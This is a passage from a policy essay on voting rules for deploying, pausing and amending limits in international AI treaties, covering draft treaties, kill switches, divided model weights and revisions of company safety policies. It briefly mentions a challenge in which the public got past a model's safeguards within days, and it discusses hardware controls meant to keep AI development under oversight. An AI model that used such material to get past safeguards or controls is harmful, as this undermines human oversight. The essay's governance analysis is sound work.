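If T + L is at least n + 1, position T is at or after position n − L + 1. Any threshold from the favourite of the member in position T up to that of the member in position n − L + 1 is then stable. If tightening takes six votes and loosening takes nine, the members in positions 6 and 2 set these bounds. In the body with eight permissive members, the bounds are 5 and 9, so the founding threshold of 7 stays in place.

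If the votes needed to tighten a threshold (T) plus the votes needed to loosen it (L) total no more than the number of members (n), the body can keep switching back and forth between two thresholds. Suppose three votes can tighten and seven can loosen, and the body has seven permissive members who want a threshold of 4 and three cautious ones who want 9. The three can raise the threshold to 9, the seven can cut it back to 4, and they can repeat this forever.

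A body that needs nine votes to loosen could therefore let as few as two members tighten without cycling. But those two members would have far more than a veto. With T = 2 and L = 9, the only stable threshold is the one the second most cautious member wants. In the body with eight permissive members, the other two would raise the threshold from 7 to 9, and the eight could never release a system without a vote from at least one of those two.

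Even if tightening takes six votes, temporary fears can have lasting effects. Suppose six members raise the threshold to 8 after an accident and later learn that the system was not to blame. All ten can agree to return to 7, but the threshold stays at 8 if two of them object because they have found that it holds back a competitor. Over time the threshold may rise with each alarm and fall only when almost everyone agrees. Impartial members would accept this rule only if they thought a threshold that was too loose did much more harm than one that was too strict.

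Members may also be able to use a one-directional rule to change the rule itself. If making loosening harder counts as tightening, six votes are enough to raise the requirement for loosening from nine to ten. Six cautious members who expected to stay cautious would have a reason to do this, because any one of them could then block any loosening. Undoing the change would take all ten votes. The rule would probably be more stable if tightening the threshold took six votes but changing the numbers 6 and 9, in either direction, took nine. In the body with eight permissive members, those eight would be one vote short of weakening the rule, and the other two could not strengthen it.

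The drafters would still have to say which changes count as tightening. A stricter rule for public releases might suit a leader that mainly uses its systems internally, and the leader's systems might be the only ones that can pass a stricter safety test. Six members could adopt either change as a tightening, although it would mostly restrain the leader's rivals.

### The amendment clause must cover itself

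A nine-vote rule for changing the deployment threshold gives little protection if seven votes can change the rule itself. Seven members could first reduce the requirement to seven votes and then cut the threshold. California's voters needed only one step, because a simple majority could always change the two-thirds rule for school bonds. The amendment clause has to apply to itself to close the two-step route. Barbera and Jackson note that their constitution (s, S) in effect does this, since the same S governs all higher levels of change.

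In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that an amendment clause could authorize its own replacement. Suppose a treaty can be amended only with nine votes, and nine members vote to require only seven from now on. The new clause gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it by allowing amendments with seven votes. Ross thought that a valid argument could not have a conclusion that contradicted its own premise, so he concluded that the authority must come from an unwritten higher rule, which requires people to obey the existing amending authority until it names a successor.

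The philosopher Peter Suber argued in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal systems do amend their own amendment clauses, and that such changes are valid because people accept them, even if they are paradoxical in formal logic. Another common reply is that the old and new clauses apply at different times, so they don't conflict.

For a joint AI body, the practical danger is a treaty that doesn't say whether or how its amendment clause can be changed. One member could then argue that nobody can ever change the clause, and another that an ordinary vote is enough. The members would probably have this argument just when a leader wanted a new threshold.

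Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Its starting rules are either mutable or immutable. To repeal an immutable rule, players must first make it mutable and then vote to repeal it. After the opening rounds, a simple majority can pass ordinary changes, but making an immutable rule mutable still requires a unanimous vote unless the players have changed that requirement.

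British law has faced the same problem. The Parliament Act 1911 let the House of Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords after a delay of about two years. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to cut the delay to one year, and in 2005 the Law Lords held that the change was valid. The 1911 Act does not allow the Commons to use the procedure to extend its own maximum term. Several of the judges thought the Commons could not get around this by first using the procedure to delete the exception, although Lord Bingham disagreed.

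Members can also use self-amendment to make a rule stricter. If amendments take eight votes, the eight permissive members can cut the deployment threshold to 5 and then raise the amendment requirement to ten. The two cautious members, or any later majority that regretted the change, would need all ten votes to reverse it. Tsebelis, in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, gives a real example of a small majority binding a later one. Israel's parliament can pass its Basic Laws by simple majority, yet some of their provisions require a higher threshold to change.

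As a remedy, McGinnis and Rappaport proposed in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that adopting a rule should take as many votes as repealing it. The eight permissive members would then need all ten votes to require unanimity for amendments. Six cautious members likewise could not, on their own, require ten votes to loosen the threshold.

### Whether strictness drives members out

The fourth premise is that members will stay under rules they can't change. A member that can do better alone may leave, and a strict amendment rule makes it harder for the others to offer better terms to keep that member.

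In the earlier example, a leader that loses 0.7 from an unwanted pause will leave if the pause threshold stays at 4 but will stay if the others raise it to 5, which would harm each of them very little. Suppose each of the nine other members has an 80 per cent chance of believing the threat and votes for the concession only if it does. By the same calculation as for evidence that is hard to share, the amendment fails 9 per cent of the time if it needs seven votes and 56 per cent of the time if it needs nine. Under the strict rule, the body would therefore often lose its most important member.

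An easy amendment rule has the opposite fault of rewarding bluffing. A leader that would never leave can win the same concession by convincing six others that it might. Which fault is worse depends on how good the leader's outside option is and how well the others can judge it. A strict rule is fairly safe if the others know that the leader needs their chips or markets, but it can't keep a leader in the agreement if that leader could easily manage alone.

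Older constitutions suggest that making a text very hard to amend doesn't make it last. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert recalls that John Locke wrote the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina in 1669 to be unamendable and permanent, but they did not last. He says the average constitution has lasted 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to any amendment. Albert notes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that the states never amended it. They replaced it with a new constitution that took effect after nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

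Members may also stay and change a rule's meaning, as the US Senate did with its rule on ending debate. Pozen and Schmidt, in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, quote the legal scholar Richard Kay, who attributes most of what now counts as US constitutional law to developments outside the written text. But Merrill (2018) argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that when courts update a text nobody can amend, their decisions become hard to change too, because a court that overruled many of its own precedents would seem unfaithful to the law. He suggests that when two texts apply to a dispute, courts should settle it under the one that is easier to amend. A joint AI body could apply this advice by putting technical definitions in an annex that members can update. But if the annex defined "deployment", members could weaken the seven-vote rule by changing that definition, without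 amending the rule.

McGinnis and Rappaport think informal change is one reason formal amendments are scarce. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution*, a reply to them, agrees that failing to use formal amendment has done Americans great harm. Its example is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed legal equality between the sexes. As the Supreme Court decided more sex-equality cases in the 1970s, supporters found it harder to argue that the amendment would make a significant legal difference.

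If informal change and habit matter this much, formal difficulty may be a poor guide to how often a constitution changes. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, tested this on 790 current and past constitutions. They compared features of the amendment rule, such as the required majority and the number of bodies that must approve a change, with what they call amendment culture, or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and this measure predicted the amendment rate better than the formal rules did. Constitutions with higher voting thresholds were even amended more often.

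Tsebelis (2025), in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, raises three objections. He sees no good reason why past amendments should determine present ones. He finds that most of the democracies he studied kept similar amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so persistent rules may explain what looks like a persistent culture. He also argues that including the past amendment rate in a regression can hide real effects. He created artificial data in which three features of the amendment rule had true effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 and the past rate had an effect of 0.8. With 100 countries, a regression of the same type estimated the first three at −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01 and the past rate at 0.98.

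Tarabar and Young (2019) also question the measure in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* Tsebelis reports that it loses statistical significance when they add survey data on individualism and discomfort with uncertainty. These objections weaken the evidence that amendment rules don't matter, without showing how much they do.

Another of Tsebelis's simulations suggests that a strict rule might guarantee little in a single body. He gave formal difficulty a true effect of −0.6 on the amendment rate and let informal influences vary much more than the formal rules. With 100 countries, his estimate was −0.62, but formal difficulty explained only about 6 per cent of the differences between countries. With five countries, the estimate was −1.39, more than twice the true effect. On these assumptions, strictness lowers the amendment rate on average, but informal influences could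 easily outweigh it in any one case. A joint AI body would also have no previous constitution from which to judge its amendment culture, so its founders would have little evidence of how members would treat a nine-vote rule until one of them wanted to change it.

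## Amendment and exit clauses in AI proposals and company safety policies

The drafters of an AI treaty have to choose an amendment rule before they know how members will treat it. The rules in three recent texts differ widely. Forethought's draft would set up a joint project to build AGI. Scher and colleagues want the US and China to lead an agreement that prevents superintelligence. Finke asks how a treaty that limits the computing power used in training should end. No government has adopted any of them.

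| | Joint AGI project | US–Chinese agreement | Treaty with a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Two-thirds of votes to deploy, simple majority for most other decisions | Consent of both council members | A fixed limit, with no vote on individual systems |
| Amendment rule | Two-thirds of votes | Consent of both council members | Agreement among the parties on conditions for raising the limit |
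| Review or end date | New terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Review every three years, no end date | Ends after five years, or seven with an extension |
| Exit | No clause | 12 months' notice and surrender of AI hardware | Four months' notice |

### One threshold for deployment and amendment

Forethought's draft allocates votes by equity. The US holds 52 per cent and the eight other founding members hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that agree not to train frontier models outside the project share 10 per cent, and later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Deploying a model and amending the treaty both require two-thirds of the votes.

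The US is therefore 14.7 points short of being able to deploy a model or rewrite a clause alone. All eight other founders together would bring it to 67 per cent, just enough to do both, but it could also reach the threshold without them. If one later member bought 15 of the 23 points on sale, that member and the US could deploy any model and rewrite any clause. The buyer could be China, since Forethought wants to encourage it to join.

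When a body uses the same voting rule to approve releases and to change the rule itself, members who lose a vote on a release can't win by changing the rule. But a coalition large enough to approve one release can also replace the rule for all later releases. Suppose the US gets the 14.7 points it needs from partners to release a popular medical system. The same coalition could cut the deployment threshold to a simple majority, and the US could then approve every later release alone.

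A higher amendment threshold would make that second step harder. At three-quarters, the US would need 23 of the other 48 points, and at the IMF's 85 per cent it would need 33. Even then, the eight other founders couldn't block an amendment by themselves, because their 15 points would leave exactly the 85 needed to pass it.

Forethought's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. This would protect the other founders much better, because the US would have to persuade five of them, however little equity they held, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. The omission may be an oversight in an unfinished draft, but it would let the US bypass the other founders on both releases and amendments.

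A second gap concerns companies, which may buy equity but can't vote. If companies bought all 23 points on sale, countries would hold only 77, and the outcome would depend on what "two-thirds" means:

- If it means two-thirds of all equity, the US still needs 14.7 points and has to find them among the 25 that other countries hold. A little over 10 points are enough to block it.
- If it means two-thirds of the equity that carries votes, the US has 52 points out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and can deploy and amend alone.

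The summary gives the US 52 per cent of the votes, which fits the first reading better. A US government that wanted to deploy would have an obvious reason to argue for the second.

Because the draft fixes the equity shares, a growing American lead would not add to the US vote, but it would weaken the reasons for the US to stay. Forethought expects the US to join in order to share costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Once the project had built AGI, members would already have spent much of the money and AI could do much of the researchers' work, so the chip supply might be the main reason left. A follower that caught up with the US technologically would have a different complaint, because it could still buy at most 23 per cent of the equity, too little to block a major decision alone.

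The project's members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI. Appointing this committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the US could apparently choose its members by simple majority and thereby influence when the five years began. The draft also has no rule for a missed deadline. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, and a similar rule here would favour members who liked the interim terms.

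### Shutdown switches and divided weights

Forethought's draft contains no withdrawal clause. Finke quotes the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, a state may withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee it, and members of a project to build AGI would struggle to argue that they did not foresee AGI.

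These rules would not restrain a state that nobody can force to comply. The draft makes enforcement a major decision, so the US could use its 52 per cent of the votes to block enforcement against itself. If it stayed in the project and disobeyed, the other members would have no lawful way to respond through the project.

Forethought relies on hardware to deal with this problem. Half of the computing power would be in the US and half in the other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that leaders of all the founding members could access. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

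This hardware would create its own thresholds. If each founder can use the switches alone, any one of the nine can stop the project. Under the written rules, only the US has enough votes to order a pause by itself, and no pause can pass without US support. The divided weights would in practice restore the requirement that six founders consent, which the draft treaty omits. An amendment that lowered the deployment threshold would change neither safeguard unless someone also replaced the hardware, so these physical thresholds may be harder to renegotiate than the legal ones.

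Kill switches and locks on model weights also carry risks. A founder with its own kill switch could shut the project down over an unrelated trade dispute. Six other founders could unlock the weights without the US, which an American government might never accept. The lock may stop protecting a model the first time the founders unlock it, because whoever controls the machines that run the model may be able to copy it. A kill switch helps against a host that seizes a data centre only if the switch still works after the seizure.

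### Consensus blocks tightening too

Scher and colleagues give the US and China the first two seats on an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body under the council monitors training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from both countries must approve such a run in writing before it starts. If monitoring then reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses.

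Both countries must therefore agree to start a run and, in effect, to stop one. The pause threshold that matches a deployment threshold of two out of two is one out of two. Either country can prevent a run from starting, but neither can stop it for long on its own once it has started. A country that pulled ahead during an approved run could veto the order to pause it. Scher and colleagues could fix this by denying a veto to the country conducting the run.

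Amendments take effect when the council members agree on them. Scher and colleagues point out that this makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to weaken it, but it also lets either country block a lasting tightening. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. If another invention had the same effect, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to remain as strict.

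The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could make that change immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. A country that was ahead in algorithms and gained more from the looser limit could refuse, and the limit would return to 10²⁴. The draft does not settle whether the Director-General could then issue the same order for another 30 days.

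The technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, even from the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and an exemption stands unless a council member vetoes it. An emergency tightening, by contrast, ends if the council does nothing. A drafter who wanted tightening to be easier than loosening would reverse these defaults, so that emergency limits lasted until both countries lifted them and exemptions lapsed unless both confirmed them. That would give the Director-General a great deal of power over two much stronger states, and either state could protect a Director-General it liked, because dismissal also needs consensus.

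All parties may attend the review conferences held every three years, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, only the council's members can amend the agreement. The council might never include any country except the US and China. If a third country became a leading developer, it would need the consent of both to gain a seat. Its admission would add a third veto, making the limits even harder to change.

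Three years between conferences is a long interval for a computation limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would become 27 times looser between conferences. Their agreement also bans much of the research behind the trend, so the limit should loosen less than that if the ban works. They accept that members may need to meet more often.

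### Limits that end unless members renew them

Under Finke's proposed treaty, the limits would instead apply at once and last for five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. The organisation's proposals would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If, after five years, the parties could not agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

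Finke takes the idea of settling details later from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its parties first committed to research and two years later agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The restrictions come first, and the members use the time to decide how to leave them.

A capability shift would have nearly opposite effects under the two treaties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that wants looser limits would have to persuade the other council member. Under Finke's proposal, it could reject any conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire, without leaving or breaking any rule. If the leading country reached its strongest position in the fifth year, the other parties would have little to bargain with.

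Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions so that the new organisation can't impose rules that are too lax or too strict for them. He also suggests a variation in which the agreement of some designated signatories would be enough to move to the next phase, so that one party couldn't block the conditions. However, a leader that lost the vote could still give notice and leave, and on Finke's assumptions little except concern for its reputation would keep it in the agreement.

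### Twelve months' notice or four

Both proposals let a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues took from earlier arms control treaties. Their notice periods differ because the drafters worried about different dangers.

Scher and colleagues want to protect the countries that stay. During the 12 months, officials would remove the departing country's large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, the country would still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if there was credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

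Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to protect the countries that leave. He considers an outside state that has acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead of that state, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would make it longer if members could reliably see such a build-up coming, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up.

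Finke bases the last recommendation partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That example is doubtful because Japan used the treaty's notice clause to end the limits for all five powers.

Neither notice period fully solves the problem of a capability shift inside the treaty. With four months' notice and a lead of about seven months, the US could be free to train above the limit before its closest rival caught up, and the others would have little time to bargain or prepare. Twelve months would give them longer, but the clause requires a country that has decided to leave to hand over the equipment that makes leaving worthwhile. The leading country would have the most chips to lose. Under the compliance model, it would give them up only if keeping them left it worse off.

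Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of holding a country to an agreement it wants to leave. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. They suggest stronger measures, including shutdown switches that let the US and China disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. These measures would have to be in place before a capability shift, since a country that expected to lead would have little reason to install them later.

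### Companies can change their thresholds alone

An AI company can, within the law, decide by itself to deploy a system, pause one or change its rules for doing either, like a voting body with one member. The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give some idea of how often developers revisit their own thresholds when nobody else has a vote.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following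 alone.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company can still pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but reaching a capability threshold no longer triggers an automatic halt.

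In the sixteen months to July 2026, Anthropic published seven revisions, five of them after the middle of February. Its main changes, as Anthropic (2026) and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) list them, were:

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | A new weapons threshold, and two thresholds instead of one for AI research |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | A narrower security standard that excludes more kinds of insider |
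| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | A complete rewrite, with public safety goals and risk reports |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | More power for Anthropic's trust over external reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Another change to the AI research threshold, and fewer staff with access to unredacted reports |

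Under Anthropic's July policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The trust can't veto changes to the policy, although since April the company has needed its approval for the choice of external reviewers. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

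Frequent revision does not always weaken rules. The April change gave the trust more oversight, and Anthropic describes several others as clarifications. But a clarification can still change what a threshold requires. Anthropic wanted its AI research threshold to capture the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. The February wording could refer either to a doubling of progress or to a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April the company chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because productivity is only one input to progress, and doubling it need not double progress.

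In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, if AI tools keep progress at its current pace when it would otherwise have fallen to half that, they have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue without speeding up, and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. The argument is sensible, but the other members of a joint AI body would still worry if the leading developer could make such a change without asking them.

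OpenAI also decides internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level.

OpenAI added to these rules in 2026 and began to rewrite them. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, and kept the older framework as its foundation. The company said it would update the new framework as its own processes and the legal requirements changed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security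 officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework to codify this.

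These changes came as OpenAI's models grew more capable, but the company mostly used them to add safeguards. According to Constantin, its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent of computing power. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shown the limits of isolated test environments. A company that can change its rules alone can tighten them without waiting for a rival's consent, which the US–Chinese council could not do for more than 30 days. But OpenAI could also end its pause alone, and undo any new safeguards that the law does not require.

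### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Both companies account for competitors' conduct in their policies. In an appendix to its July policy, Anthropic makes commitments for two situations involving "highly capable" models. The definition of that term tracks the AI research threshold, so changing the threshold can also change when these commitments apply.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
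- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can.

The first commitment makes a leader's rules stricter, which is the reverse of what followers in a joint AI body would fear. A company with a large lead can wait without losing it. The obligation ends when a rival gets close, although the danger may be greater then. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and says it will often lack the information to be sure which situation applies.

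*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if other developers release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. One careless developer could thus give OpenAI grounds to relax its rules and also prevent Anthropic's second commitment from applying, since that commitment depends on every relevant competitor being careful.

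States might want a similar clause in a treaty, because few would accept limits that bound them while an outsider overtook them. Finke's withdrawal clause serves that purpose, but a worried state has to leave the treaty to use it. A clause that relaxed the limits for everyone would keep the members together, but it would let any capable outsider weaken the treaty by ignoring it. The members would also need to decide who judges the outsider's conduct. If the leading member could do so alone, it could lower the deployment threshold without an amendment.

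OpenAI has since asked for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its November proposal, which would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would change as confidence in safety improved and people's own abilities grew. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for ending its automatic pause. The proposal does not define the first threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that it does not settle who would verify developers' claims.

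### Planning for renegotiation

A scheduled review, an expiry date and a capability trigger can each make members reopen their terms before a crisis forces them to. They differ mainly in what happens if members then disagree.

If a review fails, the old terms continue. This protects sound thresholds, but members who could block an amendment before the review conference can still block it there. Finke draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as do Scher and colleagues. Its parties have reviewed it every five years and never amended it. A scheduled review may also fall at the wrong time. If a capability shift is equally likely at any moment, members with a three-year cycle will wait 18 months on average for the next review, more than twice as long as the American lead that Finke assumes. Yearly reviews would cut the average wait to six months but give a leader three times as many occasions to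 press for easier deployment.

An expiry date puts more pressure on the members, because the treaty lapses if they fail to agree. Its main weakness is that it gives an advantage to any member that would prefer the treaty to lapse. Finke warns that developers who expect a lapse can spend the treaty's last months preparing to expand, and that the date gives every interested party an occasion to lobby. The US and Russia extended New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, only two days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

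The number of votes needed for renewal can determine whether an expiring limit survives. Suppose that six members of the ten-member body want to keep a limit and four want to remove it. The limit stays if it has no end date and removing it takes seven votes, but it lapses if it has an end date and renewing it takes seven. To keep the founding asymmetry, in which four votes can preserve a limit and seven are needed to remove it, four votes would have to be enough for renewal. Drafters can also make permissions expire instead of limits, so that a system may run for a year and then needs another seven-vote approval to continue. Members who wanted it to keep running would have to seek agreement, and a deadlock would stop the system.

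A capability trigger can start talks when they are needed, but members have to agree on when it has been met. The leader usually has the best evidence, and whether it benefits from saying the trigger has been met depends on the terms. In the AGI project, a US government that liked the interim arrangements would have a reason to deny that the project had reached AGI, and one that wanted new terms would have a reason to announce AGI early.

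Test results can also be wrong. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members who had relaxed a limit after the first result would have relied on safeguards that soon failed. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This is a serious problem for a trigger meant to stop a training run, but a smaller one for a trigger that only requires members to meet.

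Forethought's draft sets both a trigger and a date for the talks, so a dispute over AGI can't postpone them forever. But the date is 2045, and a leader that could delay the trigger until then would get almost two decades under the interim terms. A date two or three years after the treaty takes effect would offer more protection, provided the members also agree in advance which thresholds apply while they negotiate.
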